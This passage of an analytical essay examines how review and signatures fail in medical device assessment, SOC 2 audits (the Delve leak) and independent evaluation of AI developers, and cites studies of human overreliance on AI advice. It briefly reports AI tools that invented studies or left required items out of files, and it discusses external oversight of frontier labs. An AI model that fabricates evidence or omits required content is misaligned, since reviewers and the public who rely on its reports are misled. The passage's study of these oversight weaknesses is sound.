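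The FDA tells device makers to verify all outside results independently, but admits that manufacturers may be unable to tell whether a laboratory has copied data from another client. It does expect them to spot obviously improbable results. Lenz (2025), in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*, replies that even this is difficult because many firms lack the expertise. A small maker could hire a veterinary pathologist for a day to read the reports, which would cost far less than repeating the tests.

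CCIC Huatongwei's defence describes a nominal signature. The study director, who has overall responsibility for a study under American rules, had signed off the pathology records. The director told the company's investigators that the check had consisted of counting the slides to make sure the number matched the plan. The results then went into the report without the director looking at the tissue, because the pathologist, who had since resigned, was the expert. The company called this common industry practice.

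The FDA replied that responsibility could not rest with the pathologist alone. Its answer is fair, because the director could have caught this problem without knowing any pathology. Anyone who compared the scores with those from the laboratory's other studies would have seen that they were the same. The quality assurance staff, whose job is to inspect each study, also missed it.

When the agency cannot rely on the data, it cannot find a device equivalent to its predicate, and the device stays off the market. Several of the affected makers may have been honest clients with sound products. The agency has not published how many submissions it turned down for this reason, or how many devices it cleared in earlier years based on the same laboratories' work. It was also slow to act, sending its letter rejecting CCIC Huatongwei's data 17 months after its inspectors gave the company their findings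 in January 2025.

The laboratory staff did this copying with photocopies, some already filled in, and did not need AI. Software could vary the invented data for each client, as it could with BF Borgers's copied audit papers, and a search for duplicates would then find nothing. Investigators would have to compare the reports with purchases, as Schmitt proposed for PIP, to check, for example, whether a laboratory that reported on 400 guinea pigs had bought that many and the feed for them.

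### What the 2017 regulation changed

Defenders of the European system reply that the PIP and mandarin net cases both happened under older rules. The EU began revising those rules before either scandal, and the European Commission ran a "stress test" of its plans against the PIP case. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) has applied since May 2021 and lists the supervision of notified bodies among the areas to be strengthened.

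Several of the regulation's rules address particular failures. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices, neither of which they had to do at PIP. Manufacturers already had to declare that they had no application for the same quality system with another notified body. They must now also disclose any earlier application that they withdrew or that another body refused, but they can still ask several bodies for a price, as Schouten did. National authorities assess notified bodies jointly with experts from the Commission and other member states. Manufacturers must have a named person responsible for regulatory compliance, but they still choose and pay the notified body.

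It is difficult to measure whether assessments have become more accurate. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission used when it proposed longer deadlines. That is about one certificate for every four applications, but most of the others were still pending, not refused. A body might take a long time because its staff read carefully or because it has too few of them. Even a refusal rate would be ambiguous, since it rises both when assessors become stricter and when manufacturers submit worse files.

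In an older study, RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, examined technical documents from 19 manufacturers under the previous rules. For 95% of them, which must be 18 of the 19, a substantial part of the required documentation was inadequate, with major shortcomings in areas including risk analysis and sterilisation. People had written these files without language models. RIVM advised manufacturers to consult their notified bodies more before starting clinical investigations, so some of the devices may still have been in trials, in which case no assessor had yet approved their files.

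Stricter assessment also takes more hours, and the AI Act will add to the work. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, has warned the Commission about a shortage of organisations able to assess AI devices. In September 2026, speakers from the Commission, industry and notified bodies discussed proposed reforms of the device rules, according to *Convergence* (2026) from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The society's members prepare and assess device submissions.

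### AI on both sides of the desk

Manufacturers and assessors have begun using AI to save time. At a RAPS conference in Lisbon in May 2026, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt said he could tell which auditors had adopted it because their questions had suddenly become more polished and more numerous. He also said that at least three national authorities were working on AI for market surveillance (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Euro Convergence*).

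TÜV SÜD, a large German notified body, trained its internal system, IDAS, on files that manufacturers volunteered. The system checks whether a submission is complete, compares blocks of text for consistency, recognises references to standards and marks changes between versions. GMED, a French notified body, has moved more slowly. It first built an online portal for applications and is now working out where AI would help, starting with similar simple checks.

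A completeness check of the mandarin dossier should have found the missing translations and the missing risk management file within seconds. It would not have flagged the injury rate, because the dossier included one and could have repeated it consistently on every page. Used well, the software would leave the assessors more time to ask whether a one-in-three chance of permanent injury was acceptable, but poor use would produce a list of small defects for the manufacturer to fix, much like the one Schouten says she received.

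An audience member in Lisbon asked who would be responsible if a manufacturer's AI made an error, the notified body missed it and a patient was harmed. Vollebregt answered that the human who decided what went into the submission would be responsible. Tom Patten of GMED agreed that manufacturers must confirm the accuracy of their own documents, but said people tend to take the convenient path. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said assessors must base decisions on the actual documentation, not an AI summary.

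The panellists' longer-term plans are in tension with these answers. Vollebregt insisted that a qualified human must decide, but also imagined manufacturers' and notified bodies' AIs dealing with each other directly, signing off simple matters and referring the rest to people. TÜV SÜD is also considering such a link. Somebody would have to define "simple", and a wrong version number can look simple even when it means that the test report belongs to a different device.

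The subject came up again in November 2026 at a RAPS conference in Barcelona on AI in regulation. One panel discussed how notified bodies and manufacturers use AI, and the headline of RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* mentions pitfalls as well as uses. According to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, speakers on another panel warned against relying too much on AI and urged regulatory staff to learn more about it.

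The FDA has adopted AI faster than most notified bodies. In June 2025 it gave its staff, including scientific reviewers, a language model tool called Elsa, which can summarise reports of harm and compare product labels. The following month, some employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. The agency said that staff did not have to use it, and in December 2025 it offered them AI agents for tasks including premarket reviews. A manufacturer's reviewer and an FDA reviewer may therefore both use a language model to read the same submission.

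### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

Two programs, like two human readers, add little to each other if they miss the same errors. Suppose a manufacturer's drafts contain 100 serious errors, and its own software and the notified body's software each find 90% of the errors in whatever they read. If the two miss errors independently, only one error should remain. But if both use the same language model in the same way, the ten errors left after the manufacturer's check are ones the model cannot detect, so the second check may find none of them, leaving ten errors where the assessors expect one.

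The notified body would not discover this by testing its software on new errors, because the software would still find 90% of them. It would have to test on errors that a manufacturer's own AI check missed and a person later found. A different, less capable checker could be more useful than a second run of the same model. If it finds 60% of all errors, and the same share of those the model overlooks, it would catch six of the ten. In practice, the same model gives somewhat different answers each time and two companies will give it different instructions, so the second run would probably find something.

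The most dangerous shared mistakes are omissions. If a drafting model relies on an outdated version of a standard, the file will lack any newly required test, and a checking model that relies on the same version will not flag the omission. Purolea's AI agent left out process validation in this way, and human inspectors noticed. An assessor who starts from the software's list of questions could also miss such a gap.

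AI could help assessors more by comparing files than by rereading each one. The FDA caught the copied data because it received reports from many clients, but in Europe the reports are spread across notified bodies. If a laboratory sells the same invented results to two manufacturers, and each picks one of ten notified bodies at random, both copies have only a one in ten chance of reaching the same body. With five copies, the chance that at least two meet rises to about 70%, but by then five devices may be on sale. Notified bodies could catch the first pair by comparing test results with each other, perhaps as coded fingerprints that reveal a match without disclosing the data. Exact fingerprints would miss a copy with one altered figure, so the bodies would also need to compare individual measurements. They would have to agree to share those measurements, and GMED is still discussing how to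 review a manufacturer's data without moving it from the manufacturer's systems.

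## Security audits and AI developers: what happened when the reports were generated

Software companies show their security audit reports to prospective buyers in confidence, so a customer who receives a copied report has seldom seen the original and cannot recognise the copying. In December 2025 a leak exposed several hundred reports belonging to clients of Delve, an American start-up whose software prepares companies for security audits. A former client compared the reports and concluded that Delve had written the auditors' findings as well as the clients' paperwork, but Delve denies this.

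### Who writes which part of a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report has two authors, the company and an independent auditor from a firm of certified public accountants. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. The former client, who uses a pseudonym, explains who should write what. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, divides the report into five parts:

| Part | Who should write it | Contents |
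|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The auditor | What the audit covered, and the overall opinion |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that the company's part of the report is accurate |
| System description | The company | Its products, suppliers and security measures |
| Controls and tests | The company lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results | What the auditor examined and found |
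| Other information | The company | Explanations, for example of why a control failed |

A company might list as a control the rule that people who leave lose access to its systems within a day. The auditor gets a list of leavers, picks a sample, and compares each person's leaving date with the date their account was closed. If two people out of fifteen kept their access, the auditor reports an exception. A Type I report covers how the company designed its controls. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

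A manager signs the assertion and the auditor signs the opinion. Customers rely mostly on the auditor's signature, because the manager wants to make a sale. According to DeepDelver's summary of the rules, the auditor must therefore be independent in fact and in appearance, and must not take on management's responsibilities or act as the company's advocate. An auditor who designed the company's rule on departing employees would have a motive to find that it worked.

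Using compliance software does not necessarily break these rules. The supplier works for the company, so it can properly help to collect evidence, write policies and describe the system. But a supplier that also drafts the test results is assessing its own client, and the auditor's signature is only a formality if the auditor signs those results without checking them.

### What the leaked reports contained

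Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Delve promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days instead of months. Then an anonymous email told hundreds of clients that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was public. DeepDelver, whose employer was one of those clients, analysed the files with people at other client companies, and the results appeared online in March 2026.

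The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. By DeepDelver's count, 493 had the same sentence about software that scans devices, and 492 had the same grammatical mistake in their text about security policies.

Shared wording proves little by itself, since auditors use standard phrases and clients of one platform may adopt the same policies. The test results are harder to explain. According to all 259 Type II reports, the auditor could not test four controls because no occasion had arisen. Supposedly, no client had experienced a security incident, made a significant change in key staff or lost a customer. The fourth control was cybersecurity insurance, which supposedly could not be tested because there had been no cyber incident, but the auditor could have asked to see the policy.

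If each client had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 did so would be

0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 7%

At 90%, which is still generous for young software companies, it would be about one in 700 billion.

Somebody had filled one row of the spreadsheet almost entirely with the letter g, apparently to test the system, and the resulting draft included an independent auditor's report on a company called g. No customer would have received this draft, but it cannot have come from an audit, which suggests that the program inserted the auditor's opinion automatically.

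Other drafts belonged to real clients that had not yet supplied a description, a diagram or a signature. These drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and the test results, so DeepDelver argues that the conclusions came before the evidence. The blank fields don't quite prove this, because clients uploaded their screenshots and forms separately, and an auditor could have examined those first. But the opinion also covers the company's description of its system, which the auditor could not have assessed before the client supplied it.

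The best evidence is the report on Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a NASDAQ-listed company. Duos Edge had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but the tests and results were the same as in the other reports, so many of the measures Duos Edge described went untested. According to this description, the audit also covered five areas, including privacy, but the tests covered only security. A real auditor would have had to adapt the tests to such a different description.

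Delve also supplied ready-made board minutes. The default text covers finance, strategy, hiring and risk, and the user adds the date and attendees' names. This could help a company that holds the meeting and then corrects the text. DeepDelver's employer adopted the minutes without holding a meeting. The employer's audit report then stated that the auditor had inspected evidence of regular board meetings and noted no exceptions.

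Delve's templates made false statements easy to produce, but people at this client knew that the ready-made policies were untrue and chose to adopt them anyway because they had no time to rewrite them. They also kept quiet when a customer's questionnaire later came back with false answers. DeepDelver describes Delve's clients as complicit without knowing it, which does not fit these people. The manager who signed the assertion may or may not have known about the false statements.

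According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months went to one of two audit firms. Accorp signed SOC 2 reports, and Gradient issued certificates for ISO 27001, an international security standard. DeepDelver alleges that both firms operated from India while using American addresses, although Delve had promised auditors based in the United States. Accountants in India can check evidence as well as American ones, so the location matters mainly because Delve may have misled its clients about it.

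DeepDelver reports, without publishing the messages, that a director of Gradient offered both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across the two. In another case, a draft had the name of a third firm, Accorian, on its cover but still had Accorp's licence number under the auditor's opinion.

### Delve's answers

Delve first responded within days of the leak, when Kaushik told clients that the anonymous email was AI-generated and false and that their audit reports were valid. But he confirmed that human error had left a document with links to draft reports open to the public.

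After the March article, Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. On 3 April the founders called the article "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and said it relied on invented claims and selected screenshots. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's internal investigation found evidence that somebody had posed as a customer.

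A day later, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Kaushik apologised and admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university. Delve dropped some audit firms from its network and offered every customer a free new audit and security test. It said its templates were only a starting point.

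The complaint about a malicious actor concerns how somebody obtained the documents and does not show that they are false. Delve had already confirmed that the spreadsheet was real. Selected screenshots could mislead readers about a few reports, but could hardly mislead them about a count of all 494.

The "starting point" defence is better, because a draft can change a lot before anyone signs it. DeepDelver tested this by comparing drafts with published reports. For a company called Ziina, the only difference was Accorp's digital signature, and DeepDelver says the same holds for the other companies. Delve could answer by publishing, with clients' permission, reports in which an auditor had changed the results. Its offer of new audits fits poorly with Kaushik's earlier assurance that the old ones were valid, though the offer is not an admission.

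### The AI companies among the customers

Delve's clients included well-known AI start-ups such as Lovable, Bland, Cluely and Wispr Flow. After the article, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.

Lovable's report differed from the usual pattern. It came from a more established audit firm, Prescient Assurance, and DeepDelver accepts that the report's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. But the system description used Delve's standard text, and the evidence included the same board minutes that other clients had. DeepDelver assumes that Delve misled the auditors. If so, an independent auditor that wrote its own conclusions still relied on invented evidence, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's file.

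Two of Delve's other customers soon had serious security incidents. One was LiteLLM, an open-source software library. In late March, attackers took over the account that publishes it and released two malicious versions. These were available for about 40 minutes and stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. The victims included Mercor, a supplier of training data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM's chief technology officer then announced that the company would switch to Delve's competitor Vanta and find its own independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*.

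The other was Context AI. Attackers used its software to enter the internal systems of Vercel, a large web hosting company, according to the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026). TechCrunch confirmed in *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* that Delve had handled Context AI's security certifications.

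Attackers also break into companies with sound audits, so these incidents do not show that the companies' reports were false. If Delve had 500 customers and each had a 1% chance of a serious incident that spring, about five would have had one even if every audit had been genuine. A sound audit might have found the weaknesses the attackers used, but nobody has shown that it would have.

Five class actions against Mercor followed in the first week of April. According to the trade website ComplianceHub, one also names Delve and Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM. Its plaintiffs, White and Beltran, allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that Mercor relied on the certifications LiteLLM displayed. They had not proved these allegations when ComplianceHub described the suits, and Business Insider noted Delve's denial. Their figure of 494 matches DeepDelver's count, so it probably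 comes from the same leak and is not separate confirmation.

The case against Delve is also indirect, since Mercor was not a Delve customer. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that Mercor chose LiteLLM partly because of the certifications, and that a proper audit would have prevented the attack. Delve's own clients may be easier to sue, because they showed the reports to their customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications.

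### Who wrote the conclusions and who paid

Delve sold itself as an AI company, but DeepDelver found very little AI in the product, which consisted mostly of pre-filled forms. Of more than 100 advertised connections to other software, only 14 could collect data, and the rest were places to upload screenshots.

The AI that DeepDelver did find had mixed effects. A chatbot flagged the evidence on the platform as insufficient more than half the time, apparently correctly. Another tool answered about 70% of the questions in customers' security questionnaires, but it drew on the ready-made policies. If a policy contained the false claim that the company managed its laptops centrally, the tool repeated that claim in the questionnaire. Checking the answer against the policy would not have revealed the error, because the two agreed.

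If the allegations are true, the main failure was that the company that prepared clients for the audit also wrote the results and supplied the auditor. AI mattered little, since a simple mail-merge program could have produced the documents. The arrangement also puts unusual pressure on the auditor. An auditor who refuses to sign for an independent client risks one fee, but one who gets 250 clients a year from a platform, at $1,000 each, could lose $250,000 a year by refusing too often. Notified bodies also depend on fees from the manufacturers they assess, but refusing one manufacturer seldom risks losing all the others.

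A company that hires its own auditor, as LiteLLM said it would, removes the platform's influence, but it still wants a clean report, as BF Borgers's clients did.

Competition between platforms may make matters worse. Before signing a contract, a buyer can easily compare prices and speed but not how carefully the auditors will check, so a platform whose auditors check very little can look like the best offer. DeepDelver paid $6,000 after Delve had first asked for $15,000, and the work took about four hours plus two hours per employee, or 64 hours for a firm of 30 people. Doing it properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

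### Five audits from different partners

In May 2026 the AICPA issued guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' audit work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* does not mention Delve. The journal had warned in February, before DeepDelver's article appeared, that promises of fast and easy audits threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports. Carl Mayes, a vice president of the AICPA, told the journal that some firms relied too heavily on outside platforms without using their own judgement.

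The guidance tells reviewers that one audit file is often not enough. They should first ask how the firm uses outside platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts each audit to the client. If the answers are worrying, they may select several audits, often about five, from different partners. They then compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes or tests.

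If the work does not meet professional standards, the reviewer will probably class the audits as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality system or have an outsider review its completed audits. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers early when a firm does SOC 2 work. A specialist sometimes checks the peer reviewer's conclusions.

Five files are far better than one for finding copies. If a share s of a firm's audits come from the same template and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of picking at least two copies is

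1 − (1 − s)⁵ − 5s(1 − s)⁴

If half of all audits are copies of the same text, a reviewer who reads five at random has an 81% chance of seeing at least two copies. The chance falls to 26% if a fifth are copies. A reviewer who reads only one audit cannot see a duplicate in either case.

Choosing the five audits from different partners works well if the whole firm uses the template, but if only one partner does, the sample will contain at most one of that partner's audits. Comparing it with the previous year's report might reveal the copying, but a reviewer who suspects one partner should also take several audits from that partner.

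A language model could have varied the wording of Delve's reports, as it could that of BF Borgers's copied papers. It could also have adapted the tests to Duos Edge's description, removing the mismatch between them. Some of the AICPA's checks would still work:

| What the reviewer does | Reports copied from a template | Reports a language model writes separately |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the wording | Finds the copies | Finds nothing |
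| Compares risk assessments and tests | Finds the copies | Finds little if the model adapts them to each client |
| Compares sample sizes | Finds the copies | Works only if nobody varies the numbers |
| Questions the timeline | Works | Works if the reviewer can trust the dates and hours |
| Asks who wrote the results and how the firm and platform are connected | Works | Works if people answer honestly or left records |

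Sample sizes are a weaker check than they appear, since a program can choose a different number for each client. The reviewer can make the check harder to pass with made-up numbers by comparing the sample with the client's staff list, because an auditor cannot have tested 25 leavers at a company that only 12 people left.

Timelines are harder to disguise because the firm's staff have only so many hours. If four auditors each work 140 hours a month and together issue 80 reports, they have seven hours for each report, however well it is written. But AI can also make honest audits quicker. The firm might reasonably claim that software tested every account in minutes, so the reviewer would need to see which tests the software ran and what it found. The firm could also invent time records, though hiding how many people it employs would be harder.

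The Journal of Accountancy's list of steps does not include asking the client whether the evidence is real. Just a few such questions in each peer review could expose minutes of meetings that never happened, even if the minutes were all worded differently.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

AI developers' safety reports resemble management's assertion in a SOC 2 report, because in both the company describes itself. Claude's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had been largely favourable, but METR concluded in November that the report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research.

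METR had access to internal data for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

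METR and Anthropic disagreed about the size of an effect. To settle the disagreement, a reader needed the underlying data, enough expertise to interpret them and the freedom to publish an unwelcome answer. Checking the report for copied sentences or missing sections could not have settled it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outsiders more of this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November, covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but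 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The assessors therefore write their own conclusions, which Accorp allegedly did not. But the companies still control part of the evidence that the public sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of acceleration, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR, like a customer who receives an auditor's opinion with the main test results blacked out. METR has given them some reason to, since it publicly contradicted the company that had given it access. By contrast, DeepDelver recalls Delve boasting that none of its clients had ever failed an audit.

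Delaying a report could matter as much as redacting it. If a review takes two months, the company asks for two more, and a new model comes out every three months, the public will read about a model that the company has already replaced. The assessors can avoid some of this delay by publishing their conclusion first and the details later.

These arrangements also depend on agreements with the companies under assessment. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most capable models to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as the first of its kind in any American state. A developer will no longer be able to avoid an audit by declining to invite anyone, but it may look for a quick and undemanding auditor, as some buyers of SOC 2 reports do. Comparing five audits would also be of little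 use, because there are only a handful of developers and each has different models and records. Anyone who wanted to check the auditors' work would have to repeat some of their tests.

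## How to organise review so that a signature carries knowledge

One view is that whether human review works depends on how a company arranges it: what reviewers see, in what order, how much of it, and what they can do when they find an error. Sceptics and defenders of the signature, by contrast, both tend to treat review as one thing that either works or doesn't.

An Australian experiment shows how large the effect can be. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers to questions about news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. All three groups judged 81% to 86% of the answers correctly, and the differences could be due to chance. But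 they made different mistakes. The published averages for accuracy and acceptance imply roughly these rates:

| What people could see | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 98% |

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the design of the screen probably accounts for most of the gap between 40% and 81%. The participants were members of the public doing a 17-minute task, and specialists might be harder to persuade. Still, a company that adds AI explanations to help its reviewers could catch fewer errors.

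A company could improve its review of a technical file by taking the following measures in order. The tests of these measures all used other kinds of documents or decisions.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copied claims from judgements | Someone has to classify the claims | Indirect |
| Link each claim to its evidence | Keeping records and links current | Tested, with mixed results |
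| Decide the judgements before seeing a draft | Experts' time | Tested, with mixed results |
| Show reviewers what changed | Mapping which claims depend on which parts of the product | Proposed only |
| Cap each reviewer's load | More staff or later releases | A record of one company without a cap, but no test of a cap |
| Let the signatory refuse, and record refusals | Delayed sales | Legal practice in other industries, but no test |

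### Separating records from judgements

If somebody labels each claim in the technical file as copied or a judgement, a program can check the copied claims and the experts can spend their time on the judgements. In the Australian experiment, the type of support made no difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as where a study took place, but on answers that combined several facts, people with the model's explanation did worse than people with the full article.

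The program has to check that both the number and its description match the records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a checker for papers written by AI research agents. When it accepted any number that appeared somewhere in the records, it approved 87% to 95% of the claims whose number came from the wrong result or from nowhere, because large records contain almost every plausible number. When the description also had to match, 92% of the approved claims were traceable, up from 77%. But the stricter check approved only 60% of the traceable claims, so a person would have to look at the others. For the hiring tool, the program should confirm that the 91% in the log is the accuracy of version 4.2 for applicants over fifty.

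At some point the company may want to stop checking the program's work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the error rate below which checking no longer pays:

q = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c the loss from an error that slips through, and R the time it takes to repair one that a reviewer finds, all in minutes. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the threshold q is 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is lower, somebody must check about 3 ÷ q drafts, here 352, and find no errors. If c is 6,000, the number rises to about 3,600. A provider that counts only its own losses will stop checking too early, because rejected applicants bear some of the harm. The count should restart with each new version of the drafting software.

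In Lijo's model, a rational reviewer responds to better software by checking less, so the number of errors that get past review does not fall until the software is so good that checking is no longer worth the effort. Fewer errors get through when they are quicker to find. The model is a simplification, but it gives managers a reason to spend money on traceable records as well as on better drafting software.

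A reviewer who checks only the copied claims and judgements in a file will miss what the file leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Omissions are a little easier to spot in technical files, because Annex IV lists the required topics and a reviewer can see when one is blank, but that check doesn't reveal a risk the file never mentions.

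The sorting can become a formality if staff label awkward judgements as facts. For example, somebody had to decide that the standard suited the product before anyone could write "Tested in accordance with the standard", even though the statement looks like something a program can confirm.

### Links to the evidence

A link from a claim to its evidence saves the reviewer a search and can also make a false claim look doubtful. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments with 90 people each. Participants judged a chatbot's claims about data, which came with links to the analysis steps, with program code, or with no support. In the experiment where the chatbot made occasional errors, people with links tended to rate its wrong claims as less accurate than the other groups did.

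Reviewers who trust a text less do not always correct it more. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) gave 26 NASA researchers two interfaces for editing AI-written text. The first linked the model's answers to passages in the source papers. The second split each answer into separate claims, matched them with evidence, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out. The researchers trusted the model less with the second interface (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they changed about as much of the text. They also found the second interface harder to use. More than half mentioned lack of time, as the instructions suggested 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. The amount of editing is a crude measure, since correcting one wrong number changes very little text. Still, evidence links are unlikely to help reviewers who have no time to open them.

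Links to evidence are less useful when they point to a 200-page test report instead of the relevant line. They can also make a claim look more certain than the evidence justifies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI agents at banks, with three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the bank asserts a claim from its own documents. At the next, the bank tests the agent in the environment where the agent runs, and at the highest, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. If a technical file used similar labels, the signatory could see at once which claims nobody had tested.

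### Deciding before the draft arrives

People who read a draft first may adjust its answer instead of working out their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI system. When the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

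But most of this advantage disappeared when the first group saw the advice as well. After they had confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% in the group that had started with the AI, and the difference could be due to chance. When the advice was correct, the people who judged alone did worse, with 35.1% getting both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the AI's answer.

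Doctors behaved similarly in another study. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares junior specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions with others who had the suggestions throughout. Those who diagnosed first ended up closer to the AI (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, against 0.29 to 0.60) and were about as accurate as the others. The groups had only five and three specialists, so individual differences could explain much of this.

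People seem most likely to defer to an AI when they are unsure or hurried. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from an AI's. People with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for people with the highest confidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, and apparently further under time pressure.

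A first judgement is therefore of little use if the same person can abandon it without anyone noticing. The company could store it and have someone else compare it with the draft. Before the test results arrive, the hiring tool's risk manager might write down the risks they expect and the lowest accuracy they would accept for any age group, say 88%. If the draft then calls 84% acceptable, somebody has to explain in writing why the limit was lowered. This version is untested, but it would at least give the signatory a specific disagreement to ask about.

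Asking reviewers to name the assumptions behind an AI's plan takes less time. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. It reduced their overreliance on the AI without adding mental effort. A second prompt asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Participants considered it more helpful, although it worked less well, and they did not benefit from getting both prompts. A company should therefore test its prompts instead of asking staff which they prefer, and avoid adding more boxes to the form.

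This measure becomes a formality when the risk manager copies last year's list, or asks the drafting model to write the "independent" one.

### Changes in the product

Comparing two drafts shows only changes in the text, so it would be better to start the review from the product. Hsu and colleagues propose giving each set of claims an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it. In their scheme, some changes void the claims, some require a partial retest, and some have no effect.

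Retraining the hiring tool's ranking model would void the accuracy figures and the judgement that they are acceptable until somebody confirmed both, but changing the logo would not void any claims. Reviewers would see the affected claims, the change that triggered the warning, and the old and new test results side by side. Hsu and colleagues have not tested whether people find more errors this way.

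Somebody has to map in advance which claims depend on which parts of the product, and the map will contain mistakes. Developers with a deadline may label a change as harmless. If the system flags half the file at every release, reviewers will learn to click through the warnings. An occasional full reading by someone new to the file would catch some of what the map misses.

### A limit on load and a right to refuse

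The capacity argument implies that reviewers need a limit on how much they take on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company without such a limit. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of code changes had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

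The share of changes that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes, and AI reviews grew to cover 84%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if people can do only a fixed amount of careful reviewing. However, the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. The missing comments may have mattered little, or reversals may be too coarse a measure to show any harm.

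A company could set its cap on reviewers' workloads by planting errors in files and measuring how many reviewers find at different workloads. Suppose each file contains two serious errors, and a reviewer finds 60% of them when reading four files a month and 40% when reading eight. Doubling the load raises the number of errors found each month from 4.8 to 6.4, but it triples the number missed, from 3.2 to 9.6. The cap should be measured in hours of reading rather than documents, because managers can otherwise evade it by combining two files into one or by appointing reviewers who never read anything.

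The signatory also needs to be able to refuse to sign. A customer learns nothing from the signature of someone who signs everything. If the signatory signs 95% of the sound files and 40% of the faulty ones, a signature multiplies the odds that a file is sound by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4.

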